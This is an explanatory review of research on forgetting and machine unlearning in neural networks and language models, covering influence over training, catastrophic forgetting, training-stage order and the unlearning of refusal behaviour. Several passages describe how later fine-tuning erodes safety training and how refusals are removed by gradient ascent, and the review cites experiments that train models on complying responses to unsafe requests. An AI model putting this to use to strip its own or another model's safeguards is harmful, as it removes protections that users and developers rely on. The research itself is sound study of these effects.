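The influence of a training example can change during training, which matters for unlearning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures how giving one example slightly more weight in training would affect the loss on another. Most methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its data give each pair of examples a single score, while stagewise data attribution calculates a score at each checkpoint.

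The method makes small random changes to the weights, much as the estimates of λ do. Training on one example should help with another if the changes that raise the loss on the first also tend to raise it on the second, and should hurt if they tend to lower it.

Lee and colleagues started with a linear network that learns a hierarchy of living things, as in the canary and salmon example. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on a dog example improved its predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same dog example made its predictions for the sparrow worse. The network still treated the two animals alike in many ways, so learning more about the dog also pushed its predictions for the sparrow towards those for a mammal.

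They checked this by retraining the network without the dog, and the differences in loss followed a similar pattern over time. They also left out examples for only a short part of training, and the effect was largest when that period matched the peak in the estimated influence.

Language models showed comparable reversals. In Pythia models, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, then began to interfere with each other as the models learned to tell them apart. The influence of repeated sequences on one another began to grow after about 128 steps and peaked around step 30,000. In a smaller model, Lee and colleagues gave repeated sequences extra weight just as the induction circuit began to form. This sped up its formation much more than adding the weight earlier did.

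A score summed over all of training can hide such changes. If an example first helps and later hurts by the same amount, its total is zero, even though it mattered both times. Gradient ascent has a related limitation, because it uses only the gradient at the finished weights. For the dog, that gradient would mainly reflect what the network has not yet fit, while retraining without the dog would also undo its contribution to separating animals from plants. Lee and colleagues did not test unlearning, so it is unknown how much this difference matters in a language model.

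### Removing a part at different points in training

Most of these studies measure the order of learning or prevent a skill from forming. None applies an unlearning method to both an early and a late skill in the same model and compares the results. Dahiya and Blondin come closer, because they disabled the same parts of a model at different checkpoints.

The model's preference for the right name is measured as its score for that name minus its score for the repeated one. At the low point, early in training, the 160-million-parameter model had an average difference of −0.75, so it preferred the wrong name. Replacing its internal activity at the second mention of the repeated name with random noise raised the difference to +0.17, a slight preference for the right name. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.34, so the model again preferred the wrong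 name.

This seems to happen because two processes develop at different times. Early on, a group of attention heads copies the repeated name towards the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the difference improved by 0.80. Another head later learns to lower the repeated name's score. At the low point, it directed less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second mention. Moving the finished version of this head into the early checkpoint produced 35 to 68 per cent of the total improvement from training, depending on model size.

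The effect of removing a component therefore depends on when the component formed and on what else the model has learned by the time it is removed. These replacements apply only while the model processes a sentence and do not change its trained weights, so they cannot show whether a removal would last.

Disabling part of a finished model can also exaggerate how much the model needs it. A network might develop a component early, stop relying on it, and still fail when someone deletes it, because other components have adjusted to its output. Chen and colleagues compare such a component to the human tailbone, which no longer serves its old purpose but is still attached to the rest of the body. An early skill could therefore be hard to remove cleanly even if no later skill depends on it.

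## What is forgotten first when training continues

Researchers call passive forgetting catastrophic when it is severe. The best evidence that passive forgetting is last in, first out comes from image classifiers.

### Pictures that networks learn slowly

Hacohen and Tuytelaars split CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, into two tasks of 50 classes each. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, for 100 epochs on the first task and then 100 on the second. They defined a picture's learning speed as the share of the first 100 epochs at the end of which the network labelled it correctly.

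The published version, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025), describes the result in terms of speed instead of order. Speed fits the measure better, because a picture that the network learns early and then loses for a while also gets a lower score.

After the switch to the second task, the networks mostly remembered the pictures they had learned quickly and forgot the ones they had learned slowly. Hacohen and Tuytelaars grouped the test pictures by the percentage of networks that remembered them, and averaged the learning speeds in each group. The correlation between the percentage and the average speed was 0.995.

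This number greatly overstates how well anyone could predict the fate of a single picture. With ten networks, the percentage can take only eleven values, so the correlation describes about eleven averages instead of thousands of pictures. Suppose, for example, that the eleven groups are equally large and their average speeds rise with the percentage in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.8. The correlation between the averages and the percentages is then exactly 1. But if the pictures in each group vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation across individual pictures is only 0.62.

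Part of the correlation also comes from the definition of "remembered", which requires a correct label after both tasks. A test picture that the network never learned has a low learning speed and counts as not remembered, although there was nothing to forget. The same pattern appeared for training pictures, where this effect should be smaller because networks usually end up labelling nearly all of them correctly. It also appeared with two other image collections and with smaller networks.

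Replay reduces forgetting by mixing some stored examples from the old task into the new training. Hacohen and Tuytelaars stored 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 pictures, which is 4, 12 or 40 per cent of the data. Networks with more stored pictures remembered most of the pictures that the others remembered, plus some that had been learned more slowly. The average learning speed of the remembered pictures fell almost linearly as the store grew (the correlation, again based on averages, had an absolute value of 0.966). Replay therefore moved the cut-off between remembered and forgotten pictures but left the order of forgetting much the same.

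They also used learning speed to choose which pictures to store, leaving out those learned fastest and slowest. With a 4 per cent store on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, accuracy over both tasks was 89.0 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for a random choice. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 2.5 points, but the standard errors were 7 to 9 points, so the gain could easily be chance.

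The best choice of pictures barely changed when the second task used different classes, rotated pictures or random labels. This suggests that how easily a network forgets a picture depends largely on the picture and the first task. Similarly, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low Rank Example Associations* reports that how much a language model forgets an old example after learning a new task is often close to the product of one number for the example and one for the task. If this were exact, the old examples would rank in the same order, from most to least forgotten, after every new task that caused forgetting.

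### Learning and forgetting in language models

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) compared the two orders in Llama 2 7B. They used 21 sets of two-choice questions, on subjects such as science and whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned the model on the right answers, then on random answers, then on the right answers again.

Across tasks, the examples the model learned first were typically the last it forgot, a correlation that Zhang, Choshen and Andreas call consistent but modest. An example's learning time was the first epoch of the final stage at which the model's confidence in the right answer was at least 0.6. Its forgetting time was the first epoch of training on random answers at which that confidence was 0.6 or lower. The comparison left out examples the model never learned or never forgot.

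The result supports last in, first out only indirectly. Training on random answers is a deliberate attempt at removal, like gradient ascent, and it contradicts what the model knows. The learning times were also measured as the model relearned the answers after that attempt, so they need not match the order in which it first learned them. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas suggest that the correlation is weak because fine-tuning mostly adapts the model to a task and teaches it few new abilities.

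The differences between tasks were much more striking. After training on random answers, the model still got 86 per cent of new questions right on an easy science set, but only 50 per cent, the level of guessing, on a harder set from the same source. But difficulty did not predict forgetting across all the tasks. Even where the model's answers had become random, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could still pick out the right answers, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

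In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) appear at first to have found the opposite. They taught language models about concepts with invented names and then trained the models on unrelated biographies. The concepts the models had learned most strongly were the ones they forgot most.

But this result is about how strongly a model learned something, which can differ from how early it learned it. Part of the correlation may also come from how the two measures are calculated. Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the model's scores for the right answer before the first stage, after it and after the second. Yao and colleagues measure learning as s₁ − s₀ and forgetting as s₁ − s₂. If s₁ is high for one concept by chance, both measures rise.

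### Why some examples take longer to learn

Networks may learn an example late for several reasons, some of which make forgetting more likely than others. To separate these reasons, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) randomly divided training sets into two halves in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained a network on the first half until it classified every example correctly, then continued training it on the second half. An example's learning time is the epoch in the first stage from which the network always classifies it correctly, and its second-split forgetting time is the epoch in the second stage from which the network always misclassifies it.

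Both halves contain the same classes, whereas the second task in the CIFAR-100 experiment contained none of the old ones. The second half can therefore reinforce much of what the network learned from the first. Maini and colleagues compared three kinds of examples that networks tend to learn late:

| Kind of example | What happens during the second half |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled: someone gave it a wrong label | The network forgets it quickly |
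| Rare: it belongs to a very small group | The network forgets it slowly |
| Complex: it belongs to a group that is harder to learn | The network rarely forgets it |

Suppose the first half contains a picture of a cat labelled "truck". The second half contains many correctly labelled cats, and each of them pushes the network away from "truck". The same pictures reinforce the label of an unusual but correctly labelled cat. If a picture is unlike anything in the second half, nothing there directly reinforces or opposes its label, so the network forgets it only gradually, as small changes to the weights add up.

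Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, assuming that the average inputs of different groups are perpendicular. Partway through the second stage, the classifier no longer gives the mislabelled example its wrong label but still classifies the rare one correctly. With unlimited training it forgets both, but very probably keeps the complex examples.

The effect also appears in real data. When the language model BERT was fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews, one of the first it forgot was "Lacks depth", which the dataset mislabels as positive. In CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent wrong labels, many mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures had the same learning times, but the network forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled picture chosen at random, forgetting time picks out the mislabelled one 94 per cent of the time,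 compared with 74 per cent for learning time.

The contrast is less clear with other measures of learning. Learning speed, which counts the epochs with a correct label, gives 90 per cent on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, this is slightly better than the 87 per cent for forgetting time. Learning speed therefore already reflects some of the conflict between an example and the rest of the data.

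A network can also forget and relearn examples during ordinary training on a fixed dataset. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that the pictures a network forgot most often were mislabelled. Yet Maini and colleagues found that counting how often a network forgot each picture did not reliably detect wrong labels. They suggest that a network may learn some mislabelled pictures so late that it has little time left to forget them.

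Their evidence on rare examples is also limited. One experiment used groups ranging from 500 pictures down to 32. Networks learned the small groups later but did not forget them noticeably faster. However, the random split left about 16 pictures from the smallest group in each half, so training on the second half still reinforced even that group. A network trained with a very low learning rate in the second stage may forget no examples of any kind.

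Networks forget the three kinds of examples at different rates, so learning something late is not enough to make it fragile. Forgetting seems to depend on whether later data contradict an example, support it or contain nothing like it. Learning late is therefore better seen as a symptom of fragility than a cause. Similarly, weight decay in a linear network removes the last-learned mode first only when that mode also has the smallest singular value. Weak support from later data could also explain why networks forgot hard pictures in the CIFAR-100 experiment, where the second task contained none of the old classes.

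### Changing the order of training stages

Changing only the order of the data can show whether timing itself has an effect. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on solutions to coding problems, either in a set order or shuffled. Both versions fitted the newest solutions about equally well. On older solutions, the loss of the model trained in order stopped falling and then rose slowly, while the shuffled model's loss stayed lower. *CurLL* (2025), which trains language models on skills from a curriculum based on child development, also concludes that data order alone can affect forgetting.

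Stage order can affect what a model forgets, but in the coding experiment the model lost older material and kept the newest, which is the opposite of last in, first out. Even in the CIFAR-100 experiment, the networks forgot the first task, and the hypothesis described only which pictures they lost within that task.

The order of training stages matters in practice for safety, because a company may train a model to behave safely and release it, after which other people fine-tune it for their own purposes. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of order on safety and capability tasks. The three safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), answering questions without social bias (BBQ), and responding gracefully to criticism after an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The three capability tasks were science questions (ARC) and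 two sets of common-sense questions (CQA and CQA2).

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each of the nine possible pairs, in both orders. Every task had 2,261 examples and 100 training steps, and they averaged the results over three runs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the first task after training on the second.

| Pair of tasks | Safety loss when safety came first | Capability loss when capability came first |
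|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen and ARC | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ToxiGen and CQA | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| ToxiGen and CQA2 | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| BBQ and ARC | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| BBQ and CQA | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| BBQ and CQA2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues and ARC | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues and CQA | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SaFeRDialogues and CQA2 | 4.4 | −1.0 |

In all nine pairs, the model lost more on the safety task than on the capability task, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 points. Both figures are for tasks trained in the first of two stages, so training order cannot explain the difference.

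Ung and colleagues propose an explanation based on the shape of the loss. After training on the first task, the weights lie near the bottom of a valley in the loss. If later training shifts them by Δ, the loss on the first task rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same shift therefore raises the loss more in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

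The steepest curvature, measured after training on each task alone, was much higher for ToxiGen and BBQ than for the other four tasks. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in average forgetting across the six tasks, although six data points are few for such an estimate.

It is less clear that behaviours are fragile because they concern safety. Performance on SaFeRDialogues fell little, and unlike in the other tasks, a separate classifier scored free-text responses. Ung and colleagues suspect that similar question formats helped models retain some of the capability tasks. Forgetting also varied within a single safety task. When the model trained on CQA2 after ToxiGen, its accuracy on statements about Muslims fell ten points more than the average drop of 38 points, although it had trained on all the groups in the same stage.

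Retraining on 5 per cent of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the original performance. This suggests that much of the safety training had survived, though a model without that training might also learn these tasks quickly.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended the test to longer sequences. They took two models that already refused many harmful requests and fine-tuned them on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. Without measures to preserve safety, both models complied with more harmful requests than before. The size of the increase depended largely on which task came last, so knowing that safety training came first would not be enough to predict how much of it remains.

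### Predicting forgetting from the difference between two orders

A mathematical theory links forgetting directly to stage order. Suppose a network takes one training step on task A and one on task B. The order matters because the first step changes the gradient that the second step uses. Let θ be the starting weights, η the learning rate, g_A and g_B the two gradients, and H_A and H_B the curvature tables. If A comes first, the weights end at approximately

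θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

If B comes first, the last term is η²H_A g_B instead. The difference between the two results is therefore

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket. For example, suppose a single weight w starts at 0, the losses are ½(w − 1)² for A and 1.5(w + 1)² for B, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step on A and then one on B moves the weight to −0.23, while the reverse order moves it to −0.17. The difference is −0.06, exactly as the formula predicts. The final loss on A is 0.76 if A came first and 0.68 if it came last.

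Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested whether this quantity predicts forgetting over hundreds of steps, using small networks and three image collections, each split into five two-class tasks. How much a network forgot task A after learning task B correlated closely with the difference in A's loss between the two task orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00.

Kwapong points out that this correlation holds almost by construction. A network that learns A last ends up close to its best performance on A, so the difference between the orders is how much performance on A is lost when B is learned second. The correlation therefore does not show that order explains forgetting in any deeper sense.

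Predicting the damage early and without A's data is harder. Kwapong saved the weights, the gradient and the 20 main directions of curvature at the end of training on A, and used them to estimate the size of the bracket during the first 20 steps on B. Kwapong compared this estimate with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that scores each weight's movement by its estimated importance to the old task. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the forgetting that followed.

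| Images | Slow forgetting: bracket | Slow forgetting: EWC | Fast forgetting: bracket | Fast forgetting: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, old task well learned | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, old task half learned | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Forgetting was slow when each task had its own outputs and fast when the tasks shared outputs. Networks that had learned the old task well lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy with separate outputs, but between 19 and 35 points with shared outputs. The bracket was the better predictor when forgetting was slow and the old task had been learned well. When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved so far that the saved description of A no longer applied.

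The bracket failed when the network had only half learned the old task. The remaining gradient on A was 2 to 7 per cent as large as the gradient on B for the well-learned tasks, but 38 or 94 per cent as large for the half-learned ones. In the half-learned cases the weights were still on the slope of the valley, so a shift could do damage that curvature alone did not predict. In linear networks, too, how quickly gradient ascent removed a mode depended strongly on how far the mode still was from its full strength.

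For well-learned tasks, the term H_A g_B predicted forgetting about as well as the full bracket. This term combines the curvature of the old task with the direction of the new training, so the prediction depends on how the two tasks interact and can be made without knowing when the network learned either one. The method has not been tested on a language model, and its advantage shrank in sequences of five tasks. In those sequences, Kwapong found that a simpler estimate from the same saved information did better on two of the three image datasets when forgetting was slow.

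### Limits on forgetting in longer sequences

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, derive upper limits on forgetting for a sequence of tasks. They define forgetting as the average increase in the squared distance between the current weights and the best weights for each old task. They assume that the loss for each task is convex (bowl-shaped) and that the network sees each example once.

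The order that gives the lowest limit depends on a number q. If the loss curves upwards by at least μ everywhere, the learning rate is γ and each task has n examples, then

q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ.

When q is below 1, the difference between an earlier task and the task in position j of a sequence of T tasks has a weight of (q + 2)q^(T − j) in the limit. With six tasks and q = 0.5, the weight is 2.5 if the later task comes last, but only 0.16 if it comes second. Putting a task similar to the first at the end therefore lowers the limit. When q is above 1, or the loss is convex without a minimum curvature, it is better, according to the theory, to place similar tasks next to each other.

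In experiments with small neural networks, Cao and colleagues placed a task similar to the first in second, fourth or sixth position. Moving it from second to sixth reduced the average final accuracy from 75.4 to 73.6 per cent on digits with rearranged pixels, and from 23.6 to 21.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. Keeping similar tasks together worked slightly better, as the theory predicts for q above 1. But the theory predicts the opposite for q below 1, and it doesn't determine which prediction should apply to these networks because their losses are not convex.

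The amount of training had a much larger effect than the order. Average final accuracy on the digits was 72.5 per cent with 1,500 examples per task but 57.9 per cent with 5,000, because longer training on each new task caused more forgetting of the earlier ones.

The effect of similarity is less clear. In these experiments, networks forgot more when the last task was less like the first. But Yao and colleagues found that related concepts interfered more when a model learned them together. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 most related ones, and 0.76 alongside the 100 least related.

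Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar. Their upper limits can't reproduce that pattern, because the limits never fall as tasks become more different. One plausible explanation is that training on a nearly identical task rehearses the old one and an unrelated task mostly uses other features, while a moderately similar task needs the same features for different answers.

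## How the order of fine-tuning stages changes unlearning

The previous experiments measured what models lose when training continues. Yu and colleagues instead studied deliberate removal. They applied the same unlearning procedures to language models fine-tuned on the same data in different orders. They also proved that, for linear regression, training order can prevent unlearning from reaching its usual goal.

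### The model that unlearning should match

That goal, which Yu and colleagues call retrain equivalence, is to match a model trained on the retain set alone. To measure it, take m test inputs and average the squared differences between the predictions of the unlearned model θᵤ and the retrained model θᵣ:

d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) · Σ ‖prediction of θᵤ on xᵢ − prediction of θᵣ on xᵢ‖²

Retrain equivalence holds if this distance is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.

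Making a model match one retrained without certain examples can differ from removing the behaviour those examples represent. If a developer wants to remove the influence of 100 of 4,500 refusal examples, a model retrained on the other 4,400 would still refuse, so the unlearned model should refuse too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling the first goal "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every training example of the behaviour.

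An unlearning method is local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. The compute it needs therefore depends on the size of the forget set, not the size of the training data. Yu and colleagues tested three local methods. In the formulas below, π is the model's current probability of a response in the forget set, π₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. Each method changes the weights to lower the average of its formula over the forget set.

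- Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the response directly, without any limit: log π
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard as the response becomes less likely than it was at the start: (2/β) · log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)
- SimNPO drops the comparison with the starting model and pushes less hard as the response becomes unlikely in absolute terms: (2/β) · log(1 + π^β)

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed NPO because gradient ascent soon makes a language model produce gibberish. They proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced SimNPO in *Simplicity Prevails*. Their formula divides the exponent β by the number of tokens in the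 response, but the one Yu and colleagues give does not.

An NPO step is a gradient ascent step that weights each response by 2π^β/(π^β + π₀^β), where π is the response's current probability and π₀ is its probability before unlearning. The weight starts at 1 and, with β = 0.5, falls to 0.18 once the response is a hundred times less likely than before. The two methods therefore behave alike early on, and similar results from both are little more than one piece of evidence.

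### Why two stage orders cannot both reach the goal

A model with a single weight θ can show the problem. Stage A has one example with a target of 1, and stage B has one with a target of −1. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's final weight, as in the theorem. If the error and the penalty count equally, each stage moves the weight halfway to its target.

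Training on A and then B moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Training on B and then A moves it from 0 to −0.5 and then to 0.25. Both models were trained on the same data, but their final weights differ by 0.5. A model retrained on B alone would have a weight of −0.5, so unlearning A should produce that weight.

Each step of gradient ascent on A multiplies the distance between the weight and A's target by a constant, which we can set to 1.2 by choosing the step size. The results are:

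| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −1.59 | −0.56 | 1.04 |
| 20 | −46.9 | −27.8 | 19.2 |

The first model reaches the retrained weight after one step and the second after about four, so the same number of steps cannot be right for both. The difference between the models grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, or about 38 after 20 steps.

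The theorem extends this to models with many weights. Suppose the forget set has k examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and the step size is η. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)ᵗ · Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix. The targets of the forget set have dropped out, because they affect both models equally. Gradient ascent enlarges the part of the difference that lies along the forget inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues prove that if the data come from continuous distributions, the part along the forget inputs is almost certainly not zero. The distance between the two models' predictions therefore eventually grows exponentially. Once it exceeds 4ε, at most one of the models can be within ε of the retrained model.

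The theorem is not specific to stage order, because gradient ascent would enlarge any difference in weights along the forget inputs, whatever caused it. The theorem also doesn't require the forget set to belong to a particular stage, so it can't predict which position in the order would make unlearning slowest. It compares the two models after equal numbers of steps. In the example with one weight, someone could instead stop each model when its loss on A reached the retrained model's loss. That would not generally work with many weights, because the difference between the models grows at different rates in different directions.

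The result covers only gradient ascent on linear regression. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods, which give formal guarantees but need more access to the data or stronger assumptions. In their summary, when a model has been through several training stages, no unlearning method can be local, ignore the order of training and achieve retrain equivalence all at once.

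Two papers from October 2026 show that local methods can fail to reach the retrained model for other reasons too. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, start from the opposite situation, in which different datasets produce the same model. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen will store 3 whether its positive examples were 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. If the 3 is deleted, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but an unlearning method with access to only the model and the deleted example cannot determine which. This problem does not depend on the order of training. It disappears if the model memorises enough of its training data, but memorisation can compromise the privacy that unlearning is meant to protect.

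Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate how far several unlearning methods end up from a model retrained without the forget set in linear regression. One method lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. With a single forget example, the unlearned model's error on that example is the retrained model's error divided by 1 − ρk, where ρ is the weight given to forgetting and k measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retained data. If ρ = 1 and k = 0.5, the error is twice the retrained model's. Their experiments on handwritten digits show that methods can reach the same loss on the forget set and still give very different outputs. A large drop in the probability of a response is therefore not evidence that an unlearned model matches the retrained one.

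### Refusals in four positions

In the language-model experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether order matters within the few unlearning steps that people would use in practice. They fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Three stages always came in the same order: general instructions (4,000 examples, ten epochs), facts about invented authors (4,000 examples, four epochs) and school mathematics (8,000 examples, two epochs). The refusal stage (4,500 examples, two epochs) came first, second, third or last, which produced 20 fine-tuned models. They then applied each of the three methods to each model for one pass through the refusals, or about 35 updates, which produced 60 unlearned models.

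The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of the refusal and its 20 rephrasings, so a higher score means faster unlearning. The table gives all the gradient ascent scores and two sets of SimNPO scores.

| Model and method | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, gradient ascent | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 8B, gradient ascent | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
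| Llama 13B, gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B, gradient ascent | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 14B, gradient ascent | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SimNPO | 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 14B, SimNPO | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For Llama 8B under gradient ascent, refusals became about 18 times less likely when the model had learned them last but nearly 3 million times less likely when it had learned them first. Scores from different models are harder to compare because the two largest models unlearned at half the learning rate of the others.

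Yu and colleagues report that unlearning is slowest when the refusals come last, a recency effect they find in all but one of the 15 combinations of model and method. The exception they report is Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO. Their scores show that Qwen 14B with SimNPO is also an exception, since it unlearned more slowly when the refusals came first or second than when they came last. The effect therefore appears in 13 of the 15 combinations.

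All three methods start from the same fine-tuned models, so the 15 tests are not independent. For Llama 13B, the scores for gradient ascent and NPO differ by less than 0.01 in every position. Counting only the gradient ascent results for the five base models is safer, and the last position was slowest in all five. If position made no difference, the same position would be slowest in all five about once in 250 experiments. The effect is probably real, at least for refusals and this set of stages.

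One score is negative because Qwen 14B, when it had learned the refusals last, gave them a higher average probability after gradient ascent than before. The score combines the target phrase with its rephrasings, so the model may have moved probability from one way of refusing to others.

To check these results, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen 1.5B with four random seeds. The results for each position varied little between seeds in the first few steps but more later. The recency effect also persisted in this model with a different schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. When they varied the learning rate for unlearning, the effect held at every rate for Qwen 1.5B but only at the larger rates for a Llama model. They did not repeat the runs for the larger models because of the cost.

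### Slower unlearning is not always safer

Stage order also affected how much unlearning changed other abilities. Depending on when the model had learned the refusals, mathematics accuracy after gradient ascent rose by 12 to 36 points for Llama 13B, and changed by between -23 and +6 points for Qwen 14B. Tests of the same unlearning method could therefore lead to very different conclusions on two models trained on the same data in different orders.

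According to Yu and colleagues, models that unlearned more slowly often kept more of their other abilities. This is partly because they had forgotten less. For Llama 8B under gradient ascent, the log-probability of the correct facts about the invented authors changed by 2.50 when the model learned refusals first and by 0.67 when it learned them last. Dividing these changes by the forget scores gives 0.17 and 0.23, so by this rough measure, the model that learned refusals last suffered slightly more damage for the same amount of forgetting.

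The Qwen 1.5B model that learned refusals last was the slowest to unlearn them and also lost the most mathematical ability. Gradient ascent lowered its mathematics score by 55 points, while the next largest drop, with refusals learned at a different stage, was 18 points. Training a behaviour last can therefore slow its removal without protecting the model's other abilities.

### What might cause the recency effect

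The scores don't show the gradual pattern that "recency" suggests, in which a behaviour becomes easier to unlearn as more training follows it. After the refusal stage, the models trained on no further examples if it came last, and on about 16,000, 32,000 or 72,000 if it came third, second or first, counting repeats. The third position was not the slowest of the first three to unlearn in any of the 15 combinations, and it was the fastest of all four in seven. If each further stage made unlearning easier, the third position would have been the slowest except for the last.

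The data therefore suggest a difference between having some later training and having none. The last stage is the most recent, no later training has interfered with it, and the model already has the other three skills when it begins, so the design can't show which of these matters. Adding a stage of unrelated text after the refusals would separate the effect of the stage's position from that of the time since it ended. Varying the length of the mathematics stage would show whether the amount of later training matters.

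The models may also differ in how confidently they refuse before unlearning starts, and other experiments suggest that this matters. *LoReUn* reports that the examples a model fails to unlearn tend to have had the lowest loss beforehand, and Fan and colleagues likewise treat strongly memorised examples as harder to unlearn. A model that has just trained on refusals is plausibly more confident about them than one that has since trained on mathematics.

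Yu and colleagues argue that starting likelihood is only part of the explanation. Some of their Llama models with different training orders gave almost the same predictions before unlearning and still diverged. But small differences in log-probability can hide large differences in confidence. Probabilities of 99.9 and 99.99 per cent have log-probabilities of −0.001 and −0.0001, which would look identical on most graphs, although the first is ten times further from certainty.

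This suggests the same explanation as in linear networks, where gradient ascent takes longer to remove a component that the network has fitted more closely. In a language model, the gradient for a response shrinks as the response's probability approaches 1. However, Yu and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that largely evens out differences in gradient size, which complicates this explanation.

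Even so, a smaller gap could slow the measured forgetting. Suppose two models refuse with probabilities of 99.9 and 90 per cent, and unlearning lowers the log-odds of refusing, ln(π/(1 − π)), at the same speed in both. Once the log-odds have fallen by 5, the probabilities are 87 and 6 per cent. The log-probability drops by 0.14 in the first model and by 2.76 in the second. A difference in starting confidence alone can therefore change forget scores twentyfold.

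The gap is only a possible explanation. It would be consistent with the lack of a steady trend if a single later stage is enough to weaken the model's fit to the refusals and further stages change that fit unpredictably. Researchers could test this directly by training the models until they refused with equal confidence in all four positions, then unlearning the refusals. If refusals in the last position were still the slowest to unlearn, something other than the gap would have to explain it.

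Yu and colleagues suggest a related cause, that the last stage leaves the model over-trained on the refusals because the learning rate falls towards the end of training. But they restarted the learning-rate schedule at every stage, so the rate fell at the end of the refusal stage wherever that stage came in the order. This could explain the effect only if later stages partly undid the over-training. Yu and colleagues say on the project's website that the mechanism needs further investigation.

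In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) point out that most unlearning benchmarks introduce the forget set at the end of training, and they cite the recency effect as evidence that this is the hardest case. Their own checkpoint-based method still worked well after a further 20 million tokens of training on general text. This shows that the method works on older material, but not whether gradient ascent removes older material more easily than recent material. If the recency effect is general, benchmarks that introduce the forget set last make gradient-based methods look slower than they would be on data from an earlier stage.

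### Superficial and deep forgetting

Yu and colleagues distinguish superficial forgetting, in which a model stops using one phrase but still expresses the same thing in other words, from deep forgetting, in which it also becomes less likely to use equivalent phrases. They tested whether stage order affects how deeply a Llama model with 3 billion parameters forgets.

The researchers wrote 40 unsafe requests and gave each one three responses, a refusal and two different opening phrases that comply. The model learned each kind of response in a separate stage, in one of the six possible orders. The researchers then used gradient ascent to remove one of the complying phrases, the target, and tracked the probabilities of all three responses.

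| Order of training stages | Kind of forgetting |
|---|---|
| Target, other complying phrase, refusal | Deep |
| Target, refusal, other complying phrase | Deep |
| Refusal, target, other complying phrase | Superficial |
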